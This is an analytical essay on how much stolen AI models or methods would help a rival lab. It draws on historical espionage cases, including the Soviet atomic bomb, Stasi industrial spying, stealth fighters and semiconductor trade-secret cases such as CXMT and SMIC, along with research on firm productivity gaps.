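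Serving code is one of the things agents do worst, at 25%, so a company that stole a model and couldn't run it efficiently probably couldn't rely on the model to write the software for it. OpenAI's researchers also criticised their agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop," according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A thief would therefore need people who could spot the failures and decide what to try next. That need may not last, since the researchers also credited OpenAI's coding agent with helping to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

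METR, an organization that tests AI systems, offers some evidence of how much agents speed up research. It found that Anthropic's results on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic blacked out many of the details that had most influenced METR's judgment.

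In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep their agents. If 70% of the compute with agents is as good as 100% without them, the agents are worth about as much as a 1.4-fold increase in compute. If stolen agents were worth the same to a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, the rival's disadvantage would fall from 10-fold to about 7-fold. Theft would help less than that, because the rival could already use open-weight models that are only months behind.

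People who think leads rest on compute can also argue that research skill is of limited use without chips for experiments. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Matching that for 100 researchers would cost about $60 million a year at the same prices, though running a stolen model should cost less. Agents can also propose many more experiments than a company has the compute to run. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

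A thief who took only the model would also lack the lab's data and internal records. OpenAI measured its agents' success inside OpenAI, where they presumably work with its code, tools and past results. The same model might do worse at a company with unfamiliar software and no record of what had already failed. A thief could get around this by stealing the records too. If the lab had trained the model on its own code and internal messages, the thief might also be able to extract some of them by questioning the model.

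A lab could respond by keeping its best research model for internal use. Rivals couldn't distill a model they had no access to, so stealing the weights would become the main way to get its skills. The theft would also be worth more, because the stolen model would be further ahead of anything the thief could download.

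## What state espionage gained in earlier technologies

Public evidence about AI theft is thin, but historians and economists have had decades to study what spies gained in older technologies. How much a theft helped seems to have depended largely on who received the secrets. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a company can use outside knowledge only if it already knows a good deal about the subject. Absorptive capacity is the skill, equipment and experience an organization needs to recognise the value of such knowledge, understand it and apply it.

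In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Companies that do their own research have a similar advantage, because the work teaches their staff to understand other people's results. But a company's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to understand and use outside knowledge, depends on more than its employees' individual skills. Whoever receives the information has to know which colleague could use it, and that colleague needs enough background to follow it.

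This suggests that theft helps most when the recipient is already doing similar work. However, a very capable recipient might soon have found the secret anyway:

time saved = time to find it independently − time to check and apply the stolen version

In a hypothetical example, a good laboratory needs 24 months to develop a method alone and 6 months with stolen documents, so theft saves it 18 months. A laboratory already one month from the same discovery would save at most a month. A novice laboratory might need 20 years alone and 19 with the documents, which saves a year but still leaves it far from a working product.

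### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the people on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including methods for separating uranium, plans for the plant at Oak Ridge and data on a Canadian reactor.

The most valuable information Soviet spies obtained was probably the design of the American plutonium bomb. The simplest kind of atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, but this doesn't work with plutonium. The Americans instead used explosives to squeeze a plutonium core, a method called implosion. Two spies independently gave the Soviets this design, and the first Soviet bomb copied it.

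The design was especially useful because the Western allies had tried to corner the world's supply of good uranium ore. The Soviets' poorer ore was adequate for making plutonium, but separating enough uranium for the simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive. So the stolen design made the restriction on ore less effective, much as Aschenbrenner feared stolen methods would offset chip export controls.

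Even with the plans, the Soviet Union had to build an entire nuclear industry. According to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, this took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists also repeatedly checked the stolen data, which could have been wrong or planted by the FBI. The programme's leaders had reason to believe they would be executed if the first test failed, so a second copy of the design was valuable to them.

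The Soviet Union successfully tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviets about two or three years, since they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. He thinks they used the intelligence well because their own physicists and engineers were so capable, and that it would have helped more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it during the war.

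In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin accepts that espionage greatly reduced uncertainty but is less sure that it saved any time, because checking the material took so much work. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, but it is an informed judgment rather than a calculation. Two years could matter a lot, since Stalin supported North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the United States from intervening.

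### What the bomb plans left out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons takes a lot of tacit knowledge. Writing in The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos because he expected the design work to be too simple. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that had looked minor to the physicists.

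A second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, opened in 1952 and is a rough test of their argument. Dennis says its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's explicit knowledge, yet their first two tests failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower holding the device. Few thieves could get such complete records or so much official support. But Livermore was trying new designs and materials, whereas the Soviets copied a design that worked and succeeded on their first attempt. Good records may therefore be enough to copy a design but not to develop the next one.

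Less capable recipients also seem to have gained less from plans. Dennis cites news reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but he thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, though it makes early failures more likely and adds time and expense.

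Tacit knowledge can also become less important over time, as people write some of it down or build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it.

Nuclear history also suggests that spying will matter less if AI progress comes mainly from scale, but that it could still help. A lab that is behind only because it trains smaller models isn't missing an idea comparable to implosion. Most of the Manhattan Project's effort, however, went into producing uranium and plutonium at scale, and spies passed on details of that work too. A leading lab's documents on running huge clusters of chips could be similarly useful to a rival, though the rival would still need the chips.

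In one respect, the comparison probably overstates how useful theft would be in AI. The Soviets needed a bomb that worked, even if it was no better than the latest American one, but an AI company trying to take the lead has to catch a rival that keeps improving.

### What the Stasi's informants did for East German industry

East Germany was trying to catch up with Western technology that kept advancing. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in Western companies and universities, and East German companies could request the technology they wanted. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the Stasi's records to estimate how much the spying helped.

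The records cover nearly 190,000 pieces of information, of which the study could match 151,627 to 16 industries by their keywords. Glitz and Meyersson then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their 2017 working paper gives the method in detail. In simplified form, the equation is:

change in productivity gap = ρ × stolen information + η × patent gap − θ × current gap + industry effect + year effect + error

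The change is measured over the next three years, in the logarithm of the West's lead. Stolen information is measured as the number of items received in the previous three years per million euros of East German output. The patent gap is a rough measure of the difference in ordinary research. The industry effects remove steady differences between industries, and the year effects remove changes that affected all industries at once.

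Each extra item per million euros went with a fall of about 5% in the ratio of Western to Eastern productivity (ρ = −0.049). This estimate could have been misleading if the Stasi had sent spies to industries that were already about to catch up. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made two more estimates, one using only the variation in information predicted by where informants were in 1970, and the other using the drops in information when productive informants stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects. Glitz and Meyersson also looked for the same pattern between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which didn't receive the Stasi's information, and found no sign of it.

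In the published version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. An industry at 35% of the West German level would have been at about 30%. The estimated gain is substantial, but most of the productivity gap remained.

The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the total return on Stasi espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's former head of scientific espionage put it much lower, at just over 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the late 1980s. He had little reason to understate his department's success, so the 10 billion euro estimate may be too high. But even his figure is far above the roughly 31 million marks (East and West German combined) that the Stasi's whole foreign intelligence branch reportedly spent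 on operations each year. That budget probably leaves out many costs, including what factories spent on using the information.

### A few good reports, and who could use them

Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. In the working paper, Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the items they graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest estimated effect on productivity, while the effect of average items was close to zero. This gives some support to the view that a few secrets matter most.

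The grades are a noisy measure, though. Items in the low-value group also seemed to help, while those marked "no assessment" were associated with a wider gap, and neither result makes much sense. Items also ranged from a short report to the technology for an entire memory chip, so a few valuable items weren't necessarily a few simple ideas.

The results fit absorptive capacity better. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by how far East Germany lagged behind West Germany. The estimated effect of an extra item was about 12 times as large in the group with the smallest gap as in the group with the largest, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By contrast, the returns to ordinary research have often been higher in industries that are further behind. East German engineers close to the frontier could presumably make better sense of the stolen documents.

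East Germany's electronics industry was far behind, and the leaders were moving quickly. It received around 100,000 items of stolen information, far more than any other industry. West German productivity in the sector was 376% higher than East German productivity in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989. By the working paper's estimate, the 1989 figure would have been 562% without espionage, so the theft kept the gap from widening even more.

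Espionage also seems to have replaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The working paper estimates, imprecisely, that a one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information reduced patent applications by about half their average level. Research may have fallen by less, because a company might not want to patent something it had stolen. But if companies did cut back on research, they also weakened their ability to use later stolen documents.

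Glitz and Meyersson found no effect on West German productivity, probably because the two countries' companies rarely competed for the same customers. Theft can do more damage when companies do compete. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2025), Kao and Tadepalli studied 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American companies, 80% of them for China's benefit. They found that victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, while companies whose attackers got nothing showed no such fall.

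They also found that American exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60% over ten years, but Chinese exports had no net gain. This suggests that Chinese companies couldn't make full use of what they took, though export figures leave out sales within China. A 60% fall also seems too large to blame only on thefts from a few companies, so those sectors may have had other problems. The damage to victims was concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays useful for longer. AI companies spend heavily on research, and technology stolen from them becomes outdated sooner.

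### Battleships and stealth fighters

East Germany collected its secrets mostly from people. Modern spies can copy far more through computer networks. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that advanced weapons have still become harder to copy, because they have become much more complex.

"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" responds to a common view that rising countries have an "advantage of backwardness", meaning they can catch up cheaply by using the leader's research. Its main historical case is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany from 1890 to 1915. Britain's *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, but Germany was soon building comparable ships and challenging British superiority.

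Gilli and Gilli's modern case is China's effort to match American stealth fighters, which are hard to detect by radar. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) describes the considerable help China had. A Soviet physicist published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and American engineering professors have published technical insights about stealth since the 1980s. Russia and China examined an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in the 1990s. China ran a huge campaign of industrial and cyber-espionage from the 2000s onward. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that American stealth technology still had no rival.

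Complexity could matter so much because the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. A machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500. Designers can ignore most of these pairs, but they have to know which ones. For example, a fighter's shape affects both its radar reflections and how it flies, so an engineer who changes one part of a copied design may create a problem elsewhere. Drawings show the final design but may not record why the alternatives failed.

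Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh each responded to the article, and Gilli and Gilli replied, in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), in *Correspondence*. Apart from that debate, there are at least two reasons for caution about the stealth case. China had its own stealth fighter in service by 2017, and the Gillis' verdict on its quality is now seven years old. The Gillis also assessed whether China caught up, not how much worse its aircraft would have been without theft. East German electronics would have failed the test of catching up, even though espionage helped a great deal.

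The two cases also differ in industrial base, not only in complexity. Imperial Germany already had some of the world's best heavy industry, while China had to improve its engines, materials and electronics at the same time. A lack of absorptive capacity could therefore explain part of the difference in outcomes, and a country can build that capacity over time.

### Where software is different

The cases of the atomic bomb, East German industry and stealth aircraft all suggest that theft saves time and money, but mainly for recipients that already have capable programmes. DeepSeek and Moonshot are such recipients, but Linwei Ding's start-up was not.

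Stolen AI code and model weights should in some ways be easier to exploit than what spies took in these older cases. A thief with reactor drawings still has to find the materials and build the reactor, and China could examine the wreck of an F-117 but couldn't duplicate the aircraft and fly it. Stolen training code is identical to the original, and stolen weights are a finished product that the thief can copy as often as it likes.

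A thief can also test stolen software almost immediately. Soviet scientists spent years checking data and had to build an industry before they could test a bomb. An AI company could try a stolen training method on a small model within days, see whether the model improved, and discard anything that was mistaken or planted. It would need far less of the laborious checking that made Gordin doubt the value of atomic espionage.

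But a quick test reveals less about methods that work best in large training runs. The sparse attention technique that Sanderson and colleagues tested made their smallest model worse, and Hugging Face had to train on a trillion tokens before it noticed a bug that small experiments had missed. To evaluate such methods, a thief would still need either the victim's test records or many chips and people who could interpret the results. A thief who steals the weights avoids most of this problem because the victim has already done the training.

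## Stolen chip technology and the rivals who tried to use it

A stolen chip design, unlike stolen software, is of little use without a factory that can make the chip. Chipmakers have accused each other of theft for decades, and the court cases have revealed more about how recipients used the material than anyone knows about similar cases in AI. Some recipients gained very little, but one Chinese company accused of using stolen methods now has a tenth of the world market for DRAM, the main working memory in computers.

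### Why a recipe is not a factory

A chip starts as part of a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with materials, print patterns on it with light, etch some of the material away and fire in atoms that change how the silicon conducts electricity. They repeat these operations hundreds of times. The process recipe lists the steps and the settings for each. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) describes a Samsung recipe for one generation of DRAM that has roughly 600 steps and specifies exact temperatures and equipment pressures.

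Almost every step has to work almost every time. A factory's yield is the share of its chips that work. If each of n steps has the same chance p of leaving a chip undamaged, then:

yield = pⁿ

If a chip takes 600 steps to make and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the yield, or share of chips that work, is 55%. At 99.99% the yield is 94%, and at 99.5% it is only 5%. Real faults tend to cluster in a few bad steps, so engineers can start with those.

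A recipe doesn't guarantee those success rates, because a setting that suits one machine can be slightly wrong for another of the same model. Intel had this problem when it moved processes between its own factories, so it adopted a policy called Copy Exactly, under which a new factory reproduces the original's machines, materials and settings in fine detail. Intel had all the documents and could send over the engineers who wrote them, but it still didn't rely on the recipe alone.

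Factories raise their yield by correcting faults one after another, a process known as yield learning. Engineers test the finished chips, look for patterns in the failures, trace them to a particular step or machine, and adjust it. Checking each correction is slow because a wafer can take two or three months to pass through an advanced factory, although engineers save time by running test wafers through only part of the process.

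Success with one kind of chip doesn't ensure success with another. In a simple standard model, yield = e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a memory chip of half a square centimetre has a yield of 95%, while an AI processor of eight square centimetres has a yield of 45%.

### Soviet copies of Western chips

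The Soviet Union made it a policy to copy American chips. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes how a Soviet student came home from Pennsylvania in the early 1960s with a Texas Instruments integrated circuit. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, gave his engineers three months to copy it exactly.

Soviet engineers became good at copying circuits. They could open a chip, photograph it layer by layer and redraw the design. But they couldn't tell from a finished chip how hot the furnace was or how pure the chemicals were, and Western export controls made it hard to buy the best equipment and materials.

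Intel released its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet computer was running on a copy by 1979. By then Intel had been selling the next generation, the 8086, for a year. Miller argues that a policy of copying kept the Soviet Union permanently behind, because the leading chipmakers kept improving. He also points out that copying suited nuclear weapons much better, since neither superpower needed to make millions of them cheaply.

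The copies were still useful, because the Soviet military needed chips and an old design was better than none. Soviet engineers might have done even worse designing their own with the same poor equipment. But decades of copying never produced an industry that could compete with the American one.

### Fujian Jinhua's unfinished project

Fujian Jinhua came closer to having a competitive factory. The Chinese government funded the company, which started in February 2016 solely to make DRAM. Jinhua had no process of its own, so it paid UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to develop one. UMC made processors and other logic chips for its customers and had never made DRAM. But it had hired Stephen Chen, who until July 2015 was president of a Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, the only American company that makes DRAM. Chen then recruited engineers from his old subsidiary, including J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang.

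In September 2018, a US grand jury indicted both companies and all three men for conspiring to steal Micron's secrets for Jinhua. The U.S. Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, And Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018) alleges that Wang downloaded more than 900 confidential files before leaving Micron. Some of the stolen material allegedly covered memory that Micron was still developing.

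UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret. It paid a $60 million fine, and prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charges against it. The facts UMC admitted are narrower than the indictment but more reliable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case*, UMC's computer staff found Micron's material on Ho's machine. Chen then approved two off-network laptops so that employees could keep using the material unnoticed. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as how close together two wires can be. So at least one stolen document was useful to an engineer who already knew Micron's work.

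The US government cut off Jinhua's supply of American equipment long before the trial. On 30 October 2018 it added Jinhua to the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it and would normally be refused. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) describes the substantial production capacity Jinhua was close to completing as a threat to the American companies that supply memory for military systems. The $6 billion plant was within months of full production, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. American and European suppliers and engineers left, and the company's production plans collapsed.

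In February 2024, after a non-jury trial, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of all charges, concluding that prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data. Micron and Jinhua had settled their own dispute the previous December. By the time of the acquittal, Jinhua had been cut off from American equipment for more than five years.

Jinhua is a poor test of what stolen know-how is worth, because the company lost access to American equipment before anyone could see what yield its factory would reach. With another year of that equipment, it might have produced good memory chips at a profit, or it might have spent the whole year trying to fix faults.

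### SMIC and the engineer who changed companies

In December 2003 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC sued SMIC, a manufacturer that had started in Shanghai three years earlier. TSMC said SMIC had hired more than 100 of its employees and got some of them to bring confidential documents. In January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million to settle. TSMC sued again in 2006, saying SMIC was still using its secrets. In November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused 61 of the 65 secrets in dispute, and within days SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC a stake in SMIC.

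SMIC had gone from an empty site to producing chips in about two years, which would have been very hard without people who had done it before. But it didn't catch up with TSMC, as the table shows. It gives the approximate dates when each company began volume production of later generations of chip technology, which are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. SMIC's last date is when a bitcoin-mining chip made with that process first shipped.

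| Generation | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | 2015 | about 4 years |
| 14 or 16 nanometres | 2015 | 2019 | about 4 years |
| 7 nanometres | 2018 | 2021 | about 3 years |

Liang Mong-song is the link between SMIC's later progress and an earlier success at Samsung. He was a senior research manager at TSMC until 2009, then taught at a Korean university with close ties to Samsung, and formally joined Samsung in 2011. Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips around the end of 2014, some months before TSMC began mass production on its comparable 16-nanometre process, and won part of Apple's order for the next iPhone processor.

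TSMC sued Liang, and an expert comparison it commissioned found that Samsung's transistors had become steadily more like TSMC's. In August 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order barring him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. It is unclear how much he contributed to Samsung's success. Samsung was already one of the world's best chipmakers and had been developing manufacturing processes with IBM for years. It would almost certainly have made 14-nanometre chips without Liang, but perhaps a few months later, and its lead over TSMC was about that long.

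Liang joined SMIC as joint chief executive in October 2017. Chinese press reports say he raised the yield of its 14-nanometre process from 3% to 95% in about 300 days. If so, the average failure rate per step fell nearly 70-fold, regardless of the number of steps. In a resignation letter in December 2020, after a dispute with the board, he wrote that his team of about 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, and that most companies would need more than ten. He had reason to praise his own record, but SMIC's lag did shrink while he was there.

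The letter also shows that Liang's skill was not enough without the right equipment. He wrote that further work on 5- and 3-nanometre processes was waiting for a machine that prints very fine patterns using extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes such machines, and the Dutch government had not let it ship one to SMIC.

### Twelve pages of notes from Samsung

The best-documented case of a stolen recipe involves CXMT, a memory company that started in Hefei, China, in 2016, the same year as Jinhua. Samsung had just spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the first 18-nanometre DRAM.

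Much of the story comes from a former Samsung employee surnamed Jeon, who moved to CXMT after 28 years at Samsung. According to TechSpot, he testified that CXMT began without even simple laboratories and did not intend to develop a process independently. CXMT offered Samsung staff at least twice their salary after tax. Jeon said CXMT's first 18-nanometre recipe was poor.

That changed when an engineer surnamed Park arrived. In September 2016, before leaving Samsung, he had copied process information by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook (채, 2026, *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*). He copied 600 steps, according to Diep (2025, *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*). CXMT's recipe of 615 steps then came together quickly, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards. Prosecutors claimed that the recipe had only 536 steps until a specialist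 in implanting atoms joined from Korea (이, 2026, *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*).

In 2018 CXMT ordered 1.5 trillion won of equipment all at once, everything it needed to reach its target output. Jeon told the court that no company would do this without a recipe it knew would work, and that this made him "100%" sure the recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this from the purchase. He had handled equipment budgets and admitted he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology.

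CXMT began mass-producing 18-nanometre DRAM in 2023, the first company in China and the fourth in the world to do so. That was seven years after the notes, longer than Samsung took to develop the process. The comparison is unfair to CXMT, which had to build a factory and train a workforce while Samsung already had both, and which had been selling less advanced memory since 2019. Still, although the recipe was worth a billion dollars and fitted on 12 pages, a well-funded company needed years of work to get its full benefit.

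Prosecutors estimate that CXMT's production cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT had 10% of the world DRAM market by the second quarter of 2026. CXMT may even be about to take the lead in cell design. Before the end of the year, it plans to sell memory with a more compact cell, which would fit 50% more cells into the same space, according to *CXMT's new DRAM tech to test Korean memory makers' dominance* (Nam, 2026). Samsung and SK hynix still have that design only on their road maps. Nobody outside CXMT has confirmed the yield, though, and a new design with a low yield can lose money on every wafer.

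### Did CXMT need the notes?

Most of the Korean defendants say they didn't know that anyone had stolen the recipe. They claim that former Samsung engineers developed CXMT's process by pooling their experience and memories. The case closely resembles the dispute about AI secrets, since prosecutors emphasize the written recipe while the defence emphasizes what the engineers knew.

Jeon said at his first trial that engineers could reproduce such a recipe from memory, then said at his appeal that they couldn't. He had an incentive to change his position in the prosecution's favour, since the appeal court cut his sentence from seven years to five in October 2026 partly because he was helping to establish the facts in other cases. CXMT's weak first recipe is better evidence that memory wasn't enough, because the company already employed people from Samsung when it wrote that recipe, and they evidently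 couldn't remember enough. But Park brought his own experience of the 18-nanometre process as well as his notebook, so we can't tell from his arrival how much each was worth.

CXMT also had a legal source of documents. It has said it built on technology from Qimonda, a German memory company that went bankrupt in 2009. Qimonda's designs were several generations old, but they would have given CXMT a starting point.

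The criminal cases are still unresolved. Prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025. In a separate case, South Korea's Supreme Court sent the conviction of CXMT's first development chief back to a lower court in February 2026 because that court hadn't ruled separately on acquiring, using and disclosing the secrets. Park is a fugitive in China.

### The cases over TSMC's 2-nanometre process

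In the largest recent case in Taiwan, the recipient was a supplier rather than a rival. Chen Li-ming worked on yield at TSMC before taking a marketing job at Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker. From 2023, he got former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that the files covered the 2-nanometre process, TSMC's most advanced, and included experimental results. Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron win orders for TSMC's new production lines.

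Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July. Two other engineers received sentences of three years and two years. A Tokyo Electron employee received a ten-month suspended sentence for destroying evidence, according to 謝 (2026), in *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*.

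An equipment supplier can profit from such files without reproducing a 2-nanometre process, because it already has the machines and experts and mainly needs to know which results TSMC wants. Fewer than twenty documents could therefore be valuable to a supplier but nearly useless to a company like Jinhua. The convictions don't establish that Tokyo Electron won any orders this way.

A second case does involve China. In July 2026 prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The accused include four former employees, according to *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026). The charges concern intent to transfer the technology, so even a conviction might not show that any Chinese factory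 had learned from it.

### People, equipment and distance from the frontier

The table compares the companies that tried to make chips with someone else's technology. It leaves out the recent Taiwanese cases because no rival is known to have used the files.

| Recipient | Did people move too? | Did it have the equipment? | Was it near the frontier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet industry | Rarely | Often not | No | Copies about five years late |
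| Jinhua, through UMC | Yes, from Micron | Until October 2018 | No | Cut off before full production |
| SMIC | Yes, from TSMC | Yes, except for the newest machines | No | Three or four years behind |
| Samsung | Yes, from TSMC | Yes | Yes | Slightly ahead of TSMC at 14 nanometres |
| CXMT | Yes, from Samsung | Yes | No | A tenth of the DRAM market |

All three companies that seem to have gained a lot recruited people as well as obtaining methods. But Jinhua's partner did that too, so hiring the right people wasn't enough. The companies that gained a lot and those that didn't differed more clearly in their access to equipment. Jinhua and CXMT are an especially useful comparison because both started in 2016 with government money, and both allegedly relied on engineers and files from an established memory company. Washington cut off Jinhua's access to machines in the same year that CXMT placed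 its big equipment order.

Being near the frontier mattered less than the idea of absorptive capacity would suggest. CXMT started with almost no ability to use outside knowledge, but it could buy that ability by hiring people at several times their old salaries. A company that starts closer to the frontier probably benefits sooner. Samsung overtook TSMC within about four years of hiring Liang, while CXMT took a decade to become a serious threat.

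Five cases can't settle the question, and they aren't a random sample. Companies are more likely to sue a successful competitor than a failed one, so there may be many forgotten firms that hired the right people, bought the right machines and still couldn't raise their yields.

### What carries over to AI

Yield learning resembles the work of keeping a large training run stable. In both, some faults appear only at full scale, and engineers find them using measurements from their own system. A rival that steals an AI lab's recipe should therefore expect a period of poor results like CXMT's while its engineers learn what the recipe omits.

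That period should be much shorter in AI. Hugging Face found its faulty random seed within a day of noticing poor scores, while a chip factory may wait months to learn whether a correction worked. Software also transfers more faithfully. Two AI chips of the same model do practically the same arithmetic, so a stolen program that works on one should work on the other without the retuning an etching machine needs. The history of chip theft therefore probably understates what an AI company could gain from stolen code if it has the same hardware as the victim. That history is a better guide for a company that has to adapt the code to chips of a different design.

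If Jeon is right, the stolen recipe was valuable partly because it let CXMT commit all its money at once when it ordered equipment, without first building a small line to test the process. Proof that a training method works at scale could likewise let an AI company that can afford only one large run commit to it without testing the method first.

Losing access to restricted hardware hurts both chipmakers and AI companies, but it hurts chipmakers sooner. A chip factory depends on its suppliers for spare parts and repairs, so Jinhua's project collapsed when the suppliers' engineers left. An AI company that can't get new chips keeps the ones it has and may be able to rent more abroad. It can keep using stolen methods for years, though at a scale that falls further behind.

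The two industries are also linked by high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and which is made of stacked DRAM. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese memory maker was producing it in volume by late November. This shortage helps preserve the American lead in compute. Korean authorities say the technology taken from Samsung helped China progress towards making this memory, 96.3 Jack FM reported. If they are right, twelve pages copied in 2016 could eventually help Chinese AI companies more than a stolen training method would, by giving them more chips to train on.

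## Why some firms stay more productive than others, and whether AI labs do

Intel needed its Copy Exactly policy because its own factories could get different results from the same documents. Economists find similar differences in almost every setting they study. Organizational capital explains part of them. It is the productive value of a firm's routines, management and team structure, not counting the value of its machines and individual staff. The view that AI leads rest on know-how is largely a claim about organizational capital.

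### How large the gaps are

Economists usually compare firms by total factor productivity, the measure used in the Stasi study. Syverson reports in *What Determines Productivity?* (2010) that in the average narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. He gives saw blades as an example of such an industry in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (2012).

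Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found productivity ratios of more than 5 to 1 in China and India. Some of the difference between countries may come from how statisticians edit the data. The US Census Bureau edits what factories report, and *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)* (Rotemberg and White, 2021) found substantially wider gaps in the original reports than in the edited ones.

If AI labs differed in productivity as much as American plants do, by a factor of 1.92, the better lab would be about three months ahead. A fivefold gap would put it about seven months ahead. Both estimates assume that a productivity gap works like an equal gap in effective compute, and both use the 15-fold yearly growth that RAND reports.

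Productivity gaps also last, but they shrink over time. From one year to the next, a plant typically keeps 60 to 80% of its advantage, measured in logarithms. A plant that starts 92% ahead would be 15 to 40% ahead after three years. Plants probably keep more of their advantage than these estimates suggest, because some of the apparent decline comes from measurement errors that didn't recur.

Productivity differences between firms may also have causes other than good management. Productivity is whatever remains after economists account for the inputs they can measure, so it also includes luck, patents and better machines. Syverson calls it "a measure of our ignorance." The developer effects in the study of 809 language models are also what remains after measured inputs, so they too could include causes other than know-how.

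*What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that management practices account for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, about as much as research spending does and twice as much as information technology. In Syverson's average industry, a fifth of the gap is a productivity difference of about 14%.

They also found that 40% of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. A company has little reason to hide good methods from its own plants, so something other than secrecy must be slowing their spread.

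### Why good practice is slow to spread

Managers may not realize that their firm is behind, may not know what to do about it, or may not care enough to act. *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) adds that managers may know what to do and want to do it, but be unable to get the organization to go along. Toyota's rivals had this problem even though there were more than 300 books about Toyota.

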